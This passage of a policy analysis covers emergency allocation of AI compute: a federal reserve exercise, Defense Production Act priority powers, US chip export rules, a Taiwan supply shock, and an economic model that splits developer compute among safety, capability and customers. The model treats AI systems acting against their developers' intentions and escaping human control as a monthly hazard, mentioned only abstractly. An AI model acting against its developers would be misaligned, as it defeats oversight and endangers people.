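On 21 August 2024, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, brought together 20 experts to discuss how the reserve might work. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe two scenarios, a leak of liquefied natural gas into the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. For the eruption, the participants considered what they would need one week and six months later.

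For each scenario, participants listed the resources their agencies could provide, the likely users, the criteria for choosing between requests, and the laws that would allow agencies to help. They then discussed what they would need from one another.

Participants saw a lack of legal authority as a major obstacle. They thought agencies could solve technical problems fairly quickly, but getting permission to share machines or data could take months and might require action by Congress or the president, even in a crisis. Some agencies had to make their data public, while others had to protect it. One agency had struggled to work with private partners because of disputes over who would cover intellectual property claims.

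Participants also noted that nobody had clearly defined how large an emergency should be to trigger the reserve. They agreed that some regional or local disasters would probably qualify. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, too many for the reserve to respond to them all. But if the reserve waited for another pandemic, it would rarely operate, and its staff and procedures might not be ready.

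The exercise provides limited evidence. The sponsor chose most of the participants, only six returned the advance questionnaire, and no private company took part, although companies own most of the compute that an AI crisis would require. Neither scenario involved AI. Participants only talked and did not move any work between machines, so the exercise could not show how long a real reallocation would take. The finding about legal authority is more reliable than these limits suggest, because government officials are likely to know what their agencies are legally allowed to do.

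### The reserve in 2026

The reserve was not operating at the time of the exercise, and it appears not to have started since. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes a pilot office with members from the Army, the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The latest activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025. The reserve is also missing from the table of contents and list of abbreviations in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), which covers $7.8 billion in requests for computing research. A small pilot office might not appear in either, but an operating reserve with 20% extra capacity probably would.

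The National AI Research Resource has made more progress. It launched in January 2024 to give researchers computing resources from partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the National Science Foundation is now making it permanent with a new operations centre, according to Government Executive (2026). It serves ordinary research rather than emergencies. But the COVID-19 consortium started quickly because it could use existing procedures, and this programme could provide such procedures in the next emergency.

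### Compulsory priority under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, allows the president to direct private companies in the interest of national defence. Title I contains a priority power and an allocation power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the priority power moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and that officials use it regularly. The allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used it during the Korean War to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, but has barely used it since.

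An agency uses the priority power by placing an order marked with a priority rating, called a rated order. The Commerce Department's rules have two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must prioritize DX orders over DO orders, and both over unrated orders. It has to reschedule other work only if it could not otherwise deliver a rated order on time.

Suppose a cloud company has 240,000 accelerator-hours a day, and ordinary customers have booked 200,000 of them. The table shows what happens as the government places daily orders with the company.

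| Rated orders (accelerator-hours a day) | DX receives | DO receives | Ordinary customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| One DX order for 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 180,000 |
| The same, plus a DO order for 120,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, plus a second DX order for 100,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

The first order takes only 20,000 hours from customers, because the company has 40,000 to spare. After the last order, customers get nothing and the company cannot completely fill even the DO order. The act protects a supplier from damages claims if complying makes it fail other customers, so those customers generally bear the loss.

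Priority ratings become less useful as more orders receive the top one. Cowan reports in *The Soldier's Servant* that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended DX, the top rating, for a national programme to build artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. If an entire AI programme had that rating, an emergency order for testing could at best have equal priority.

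### Cloud capacity and access to models

The priority power very probably covers cloud computing. Officials already use it to buy software and information technology services, and cloud companies routinely rent out machine time. The allocation power is broad enough on paper to cover data centres, but the government has used it so rarely that nobody knows how courts would treat an order to divide up a company's clusters.

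Access to models is a harder case. According to Rozenshtein, the priority power would let the government get a model that Anthropic already sells before other customers, on Anthropic's standard terms. Removing the contractual limits on how the government may use the model is more contentious. Officials could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the model, while the company could answer that it sells no product without those limits. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government. He thinks the government would have a much weaker case for ordering the company to retrain the model without its safeguards, because the retrained model would look like a new product.

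The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to refuse a rated order if it does not supply the item or service, or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The department can override these exceptions. A developer that serves a restricted model to about 50 organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could hardly claim that it does not supply the model. It would have a better argument if the government demanded an unreleased model, or weights it had never given to any customer. Testers most need these kinds of access before a release, so the act may help them least where they have the fewest alternatives.

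The act also lets the government collect information. President Biden used this power in an executive order, since rescinded, to require AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. It could be useful in a shortage, because officials need to know which jobs are running on a cluster to judge whose work to interrupt.

### Threats to use the act in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that Congress had not passed the act to let the administration "extort American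 companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped this threat and moved to a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger and the other treated it as essential to national defence.

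In a second case, the Washington Post reported in November 2026 that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using the act to pressure the board of Nvidia, the chipmaker, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. A Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). An unnamed administration official had told the Post that the act could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. Bill Greenwalt, who studies the act at the American Enterprise Institute, thought export controls on chips would have put more pressure on the company, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays the Post's story.

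Neither case tested the act as a way to ration compute. The Anthropic dispute was about the conditions of use, and the Nvidia dispute was about who should run the company. Both suggest that officials value the act partly as a threat, which can work without an order that a court could review. Using threats to ration compute has a serious drawback, because a company that gives way in private leaves no public record of how much compute the government obtained or which customers lost it.

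The act also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress had extended most of it only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). President Trump used its funding powers to support oil production on 22 October, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so Congress had presumably renewed at least those powers by then. A House committee approved a broader, bipartisan reform by 41 votes to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

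### Powers in Europe and Asia

Some other governments have related powers, though legislators mostly wrote them for other goods. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission, in a declared semiconductor crisis, require certain chip factories to prioritise orders for critical sectors. That could speed up deliveries of new chips but would not free machines already in use. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation. In principle they could take over a data centre, but they would still need its staff to run it.

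The Japanese research institute RIKEN opened its Fugaku supercomputer to COVID-19 researchers in April 2020, before the machine had entered regular service. Few existing users had to give up time, but a government can repeat this approach only if a large system happens to be nearly ready when an emergency begins.

### Costs of reserves, contracts and compulsion

An interruptible contract gives a customer cheaper compute in return for letting someone else take the machines at short notice. Cloud companies already sell spare capacity this way, and Amazon normally gives two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back. A government could pay customers or cloud companies for the right to take machines at short notice in an emergency.

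Suppose a government wants 10,000 chips for a 30-day crisis that happens once in ten years. Renting a chip costs $2 an hour. The provider refunds customers for the hours they lose, but each lost hour costs them another $5. The crisis uses 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours, which cost $14.4 million to rent, and the displaced customers lose a further $36 million.

| | Idle reserve | Interruptible contract | Compulsory priority |
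|---|---|---|---|
| Time to free the machines | Almost none | Minutes to hours | Days, or longer if the supplier objects |
| Annual cost to the government | $175 million | $3.6 million | Almost none |
| Extra cost to the government in the crisis | Almost none | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |
| Total for ten years, all parties | $1.75 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Who bears the loss from interruption | No customer is interrupted | Taxpayers, through the fee | Displaced customers |

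The annual fee of $3.6 million, about 4 cents per chip-hour, is the lowest that would cover the customers' expected loss. Real sellers would ask for more because they cannot know how often crises will occur. But the customers who volunteer will tend to be those with the least to lose, and if their loss were only $1 an hour, the fee could fall to $0.72 million a year. Compulsory priority does not select for these customers, so it may displace a hospital's work as readily as a company's advertising experiment.

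An idle reserve costs about $1.7 billion more over the decade than either alternative. It is worth having only if starting sooner would avert at least that much harm, which is possible in a fast-moving cyberattack but unlikely in a crisis that lasts for months. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the government would have to keep replacing machines it had hardly used. The council's plan avoids much of this waste by letting agencies use the extra machines between emergencies.

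Even when users get machines quickly, they may not be able to start work quickly. Under any of the three methods, they need accounts, software, data and a secure place to run their tests, and the consortium found that preparing these took substantial time and effort. A standing reserve or contract lets people do this in advance and practise it every year, whereas an official who sends a rated order during a crisis has to do it afterwards. The supplier may also challenge the order in court. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest, because the act carries criminal penalties, while asking for a restraining order that a court could grant within days. The government might then lose the machines halfway through a test.

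Training clusters are better candidates for interruptible contracts than inference clusters because developers can pause training more easily. Their fast connections also suit most emergency work. Contracts for training clusters should cost less too, although a developer racing to finish a new model might still refuse to sell.

A shortage of electricity could disrupt all of these arrangements. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a US emergency order in October 2026 allowed an electricity distributor to make large customers switch to back-up power if necessary to prevent blackouts. A data centre with enough back-up power would keep running under such an order, but one without it could have to shut down machines that another agency had reserved.

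Safety testers may also lose compute to the government's own orders. If a safety institute rents machines under an ordinary contract and the military places a rated order with the same cloud company, the company may have to put the military's work ahead of the institute's tests. The Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, also writes the rules for rated orders, so the institute should be well placed to ask for a rating. Independent evaluators such as METR would need an agency to sponsor them.

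## Dividing AI chips among states

A government's emergency powers over compute cover only the machines and companies in its jurisdiction, and most governments have few of either. The amount of compute a state can redirect in a crisis therefore depends on how many AI chips it received beforehand. Chip companies' order books, export licences and the location of data centres largely determine that number.

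### How chips reach a country

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and pay a manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. When customers want more chips than TSMC can produce, the designer decides whom to supply first. Customers improve their chances by ordering early, paying in advance and having a finished building with electricity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried not to allocate chips to customers whose data centres were not ready. This keeps scarce chips from sitting idle, but it favours the large American cloud companies, which always have new sites under construction.

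The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales*. The group supported a law to put American buyers first, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. If the figure is right, a government that first ordered chips when a crisis began at that time would have waited about a year for them.

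Most AI chips are in the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that in spring 2025 the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The data covered perhaps 10% to 20% of world capacity, and Chinese owners disclose little, so the true shares could be quite different.

The location of chips also does not show who uses them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access to foreign data centres could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If 15% of the world's compute is in China and that is three-quarters of what Chinese companies use, they use about 20% of the world's compute in total. The 20% figure is rough because the two estimates have different dates and methods.

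### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government announced explicit national quotas for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, set them out in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS wanted other countries to benefit from AI run in secure data centres while keeping the most advanced models and the largest clusters away from adversaries.

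The rule divided countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could obtain chips with few restrictions. BIS would normally refuse sales to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and to companies with headquarters there. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a default limit of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Mayer Brown (2025).

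TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The national limit therefore came to

790,000,000 / 16,000 ≈ 49,000 H100s.

Because the limit counted performance, a country would have been able to import fewer of the newer chips. For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit would have been about 22,000 chips. A country could still have trained a large model with its quota. At the speed assumed earlier for New York's RAISE Act, 49,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

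The default quota set the same limit for every country, whatever its population, which amounted to one H100 for about every 29,000 people in India and every 8 in Iceland. It also was not adjusted for how many chips a country could power. Governments that made security agreements with Washington could double their limits, so the quota was partly a bargaining tool.

Many chips did not count towards the limit. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Data-centre companies that met strict security conditions could also obtain separate allocations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A country could therefore have hosted far more than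 49,000 chips if approved foreign companies owned the rest. In an emergency, its government might have needed those companies' help to run their chips.

BIS planned to count licensed exports against each country's quota from 1 January 2025 and publish the totals on a dashboard. The rule did little to divide chips well within each country. Each approved licence would use up part of the quota, so the chips would presumably have gone to whoever applied first.

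The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS never enforced the quotas, so nobody knows whether they would have limited any country's computing capacity or mainly pushed buyers towards American cloud companies.

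### The GAIN AI Act

A bipartisan group of senators led by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then introduced the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have required companies to offer advanced data-centre chips to American buyers before selling them to China or any other "country of concern".

The seller would publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to respond. A buyer who wanted some or all of the chips would then have 15 business days to take material steps towards completing the purchase. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, that it did not foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms. BIS would have to refuse any application without this certification.

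The notice and purchase periods could delay a sale by about six weeks in normal times, but in a shortage the backlog test could stop sales completely. A company that could not deliver 1,000 chips to an American customer on time would have a backlog, so it could not get a licence for any of the 100,000 comparable chips it wanted to sell to a Chinese customer.

The bill defined a backlog by "commercially standard" delivery times, so if everyone waited a year for chips, a seller might argue that a year was standard and that it had no backlog. American companies could also place orders mainly to block a competitor's supply. The bill instructed BIS to write rules for purchase requests made in bad faith, but officials would have found it hard to distinguish these from orders placed as a precaution.

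The bill would have given American buyers priority only over countries of concern, so a German or Japanese company could still have bought chips ahead of an American one. It would also have barred federal officials from choosing among American buyers, so a safety institute would have had no better claim to chips than an advertising company. The government could have given the institute priority under the Defense Production Act, but only through a separate order.

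Supporters of the GAIN AI Act wanted to keep American customers from waiting behind Chinese technology companies for chips. MacKenzie noted in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H100. Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Nvidia claimed it never deprived American customers to serve others.

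David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. He argued that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips and that the United States would lose ground if its companies could not sell widely abroad, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill covered even older chips and revived key features of the Diffusion Rule. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned of damage to the global market for American chips.

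The dispute depends partly on whether exports take chips from American buyers. They do if the Chinese and American orders need the same factory capacity, memory or packaging. If an older chip uses production lines that nobody else wants, blocking its export gives American buyers no more chips. Neither side offered much public evidence on this point, since order books are confidential. The argument about Chinese self-reliance is separate and could be right even if American buyers face delays.

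The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House's defence bill did not contain it, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

### Licensing rules in late 2026

Part of the idea soon became policy anyway. JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

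BIS now considers applications individually, instead of normally refusing them, for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The limits include Nvidia's H200 but exclude the B200. The exporter must certify that

- the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for the company's advanced chips;
- the chips will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
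- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to American customers;
- the recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. A chip with no American buyers would have a limit of zero, so Nvidia could not use this route for a chip designed only for China. The limit stops growing when American customers switch to newer chips.

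The certification protects American buyers much as the GAIN AI Act would have, but it involves no public notice. An American company therefore cannot easily learn of a planned sale and ask for the chips, and has to rely on the exporter's data and BIS's checks.

In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to rented compute. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) does not list direct sales to China among the rule's main changes, so the January policy apparently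 remains in place.

The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. This brings the number of countries covered to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if they file reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The rule is more lenient towards the United Arab Emirates, where licences are normally approved and some approved buyers don't need one.

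The same rule formally revoked the Diffusion Rule, so no country now has a numerical quota. Buyers in countries such as Germany and Japan generally need no licence, unless the chips are for a data centre that serves many Chinese customers. How many chips these buyers get depends on how sellers fill their orders.

Courts may have to decide whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate rented compute. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also supported a bill that would have expanded its authority over remote access. That support makes its current claim to already have this authority somewhat harder to defend.

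### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, mostly in Taiwan. A blockade, war or major earthquake there could stop deliveries to every country at once. The number of installed chips would then shrink at a rate that depends on how often they fail.

Meta published failure data from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted training 220 times. At that rate, about 9% of chips would have such a fault each year. Many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, so 9% is a pessimistic estimate of permanent losses. After *t* years without new supply, the remaining fraction of the stock would be

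(1 − 0.09)^*t*.

The table compares this with a stock that would otherwise have doubled every year, an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Years without deliveries | Remaining stock (start = 100) | Planned stock | Remaining stock as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 200 | 46% |
| 2 | 83 | 400 | 21% |
| 3 | 75 | 800 | 9% |

After a year, users would have less than half the capacity they had planned for. Countries that already had chips would keep roughly the same shares of a slowly shrinking total, so the interruption would preserve the American and Chinese lead over everyone else.

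A country with 49,000 chips could continue safety testing. It would have about 1.2 million chip-hours a day, enough for 23 evaluations of 50,000 chip-hours each. Testers would have trouble mainly if owners refused to release chips from other work.

Replacing the lost production would take years. Making and packaging an advanced chip takes several months even when a factory is ready. Adapting a design to another manufacturer's production methods can easily take more than a year. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That factory made its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, but Nvidia still relied on Taiwan for most of the packaging that joins processors to memory.

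No single authority would divide the remaining supply. TSMC would decide which orders to fill at its factories outside Taiwan, and designers would decide which customers received the finished chips. Governments could overrule both. In the United States, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act, and BIS could restrict exports even to allies. Export law lets BIS issue rules without advance notice or public comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published.

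Sales to China under that rule would probably stop without any new decision, because exporters could no longer truthfully certify that a sale would not delay American orders. Allies have no comparable protection against American priority, and US export rules include no method for dividing a reduced supply among them.

US agencies might also disagree about who should decide. BIS said the November 2026 rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip smuggling, but the Commerce Department had not. An ally seeking chips in a crisis might have to persuade several agencies with different aims.

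### Owning chips, renting them or having a treaty right

A state can prepare by buying chips and running them at home. Its own courts and police then control the machines, and a foreign government cannot take them without force. The state still needs electricity, skilled staff and spare parts, and it has to pay for the chips between crises. American rules can also apply to chips abroad. If a foreign data centre starts providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, it can need a new authorisation even for chips it installed earlier, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

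Renting foreign capacity is faster than building a data centre and avoids the construction cost. But cloud contracts commonly excuse a provider that fails to deliver because of a government order. If the host state is also short of compute, it can put its own users first, and the customer may get only a refund. The country that supplied the chips can also intervene. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the November limit had 90 days to obtain licences, and BIS has not explained what happens if it refuses a licence.

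A treaty can bind the host government itself. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg hosts an Estonian "data embassy", a set of servers that back up Estonian government data and have legal protection similar to an embassy's. A state could protect AI chips abroad in the same way. Under a different model, several European countries paid for the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and receive computing time in proportion to their contributions. Neither arrangement has faced an emergency in which the host badly needed the machines.

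Suppose a host state has 100,000 chips and an emergency raises its own needs to 110,000. A foreign state also needs 10,000. The host's treaty promises to reduce all claims by the same proportion, so the foreign state should receive

100,000 × 10,000 / (110,000 + 10,000) ≈ 8,300 chips.

| Arrangement | Chips available to the foreign state | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips owned at home | 10,000 | Power failures and lack of spare parts |
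| 10,000 chips rented from the host | 0 if the host serves its own users first | The host's emergency orders |
| Treaty right with proportional cuts | About 8,300 if the host complies | The host breaks or suspends the treaty |

If running chips at home costs twice as much, the same budget pays for only 5,000 chips. The treaty then provides more on average if the host is more than about 60% likely to comply, because 60% of 8,300 is about 5,000. A state that needs some minimum number of chips to operate should not rely on that average, since a broken treaty would leave it with none. It would be safer to own enough chips for essential work and use the treaty for the rest.

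How likely a host is to comply also depends on the type of crisis. After a cyberattack on one country, an unaffected host would give up little by honouring the agreement. If the supply of chips from Taiwan were interrupted, every host would be short at the same time and could not replace the chips it shared. Spreading rented capacity across several countries would therefore help much less in a supply interruption than after a cyberattack.

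## Dividing a developer's compute between safety, new capabilities and customers

A developer can use its chips to serve customers, build more capable models or make its models safer. New chips take months or years to arrive, so in a crisis a developer can give safety research more compute only by taking it from the other two uses.

### Pledges and proposals

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team responsible, Superalignment, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more mid-quarter. The company did not respond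 to Kahn's questions. According to a later New Yorker report, relayed by the newsletter Tech Brew, the team's share was 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, which made it even harder to check. Basing the pledge on OpenAI's compute as of a single date weakened it further. If a developer starts with 100 units of compute, doubles its total every year and gives safety research 20 units each year, the safety share falls from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

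In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that the US government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, which would leave 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for new capabilities, and would rise once the rules worked.

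For an emergency, the group suggests a simpler measure that needs almost no preparation. Developers would have to use all their compute for outside customers or leave it idle, which would stop both the training of new frontier models and any safety research that needs compute. The AI Futures Project would like such a pause to include a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but expects that it would be difficult to tell safety research from capability research.

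### What developers spend now

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, according to Gan. The estimate depends on best-effort labels, and that week may not have been typical. If research used 70% of the company's compute, safety would receive about 4% of the total. Under the same assumption, the minimum of one-third of research compute would be about 23% of the total, close to the AI Futures Project's 25%.

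Figures on broader categories of spending are somewhat better. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator. Using that filing, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, internal use and free users. Estimates for OpenAI put research and development at about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

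Epoch AI, using press reports, found that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, or 42% of its total expenses of roughly $9.7 billion. This share is lower than the other figures partly because the total includes salaries and other costs. None of these broader figures separates safety work from other research.

### An economic model of the choice

In a working paper, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares sources of safety compute by how much customers lose for the same reduction in risk. Gan assumes the probabilities of catastrophe rather than estimating them. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output.

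The calculation follows one developer through a "takeoff period". This begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The developer divides its compute into a share *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers, so

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

In the baseline, these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at a pace of

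*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*.

Here *K* is the developer's installed compute, which doubles every six months, and *φ*(*F*) is the research productivity of the current AI model, which rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. The exponent *ε* is 1/2, so halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71% of its previous level. At the baseline shares, the takeoff takes 18 months. Halving the research share throughout would add 4.1 months. It would add 7.5 months if compute did not grow. The delay is shorter with growth because the slower developer does its later research with more chips.

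Meanwhile, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the hazard, the monthly risk of permanently losing human control over AI:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*(*F*), is state risk. It accumulates every month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions. The second, *k*(*F*), is step risk, which comes from each gain in capability, however quickly the developer makes it. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later hazard. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

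If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A regulator tries to minimise it within two limits. The service budget limits how much value customers may lose, in the main case to 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. Value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so reducing their share from 45% to 35.2% uses up the budget:

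1 − √(35.2/45) ≈ 11.5%.

The other limit is a deadline. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the developer.

### Time to learn and time at risk

A developer can free up compute for safety work by serving customers less, without slowing its capability research. Taking the compute from capability research instead slows the developer's progress, which gives safety researchers more time before the developer reaches each dangerous level of capability but also keeps it at each level for longer.

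Suppose a developer would spend three months at a level where the state risk is 2% a month, for a total of about 6%. If a cut in research stretches this to four months, the total rises to about 8% at the same monthly risk. The slower path is safer only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to bring the monthly risk below 1.5%. Step risk does not grow with time, and any additional safety knowledge reduces it.

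In Gan's baseline, the extra learning from slowing capability research has more than five times the benefit needed to offset the harm from longer exposure to existing models. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research therefore removes 25% more hazard than moving a point from customers. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, the harm from longer exposure outweighs the benefit of learning, and taking compute from customers removes more hazard. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time or compute, slowing capability research would only prolong the danger from existing models.

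### Who should give up the compute

Cutting capability research also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff, when the developer could give them the chips it no longer needs for research. The second delay is a large loss only if customers could use those chips, and chips built for training might suit them poorly.

The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute to safety. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 14.8% in safety and 35.2% for customers. The service losses are measured in index units, not dollars.

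| Source of the compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Compute for extra safety work can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from either causes the same loss if customers could use 63.5% of the developer's compute after the takeoff. Above this threshold, the compute should come from customers. Below it, some should also come from capability research. Customers would use 95% if they could take all the freed chips, so taking compute from them would cause the smaller loss. If they could take none, they would use 45%, and the loss would be smaller if the compute came from capability research.

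The threshold moves a great deal with some assumptions and hardly at all with others:

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Value to customers rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
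| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% |
| Takeoff of 36 months | 60.9% |
| Catastrophe probability of 25% at full speed | 63.5% |

A threshold above 100% means that taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. A developer that already devotes a lot of compute to capability research loses little time from a small cut, so its threshold is high. A larger service budget leaves customers with less compute, so each further cut hurts them more.

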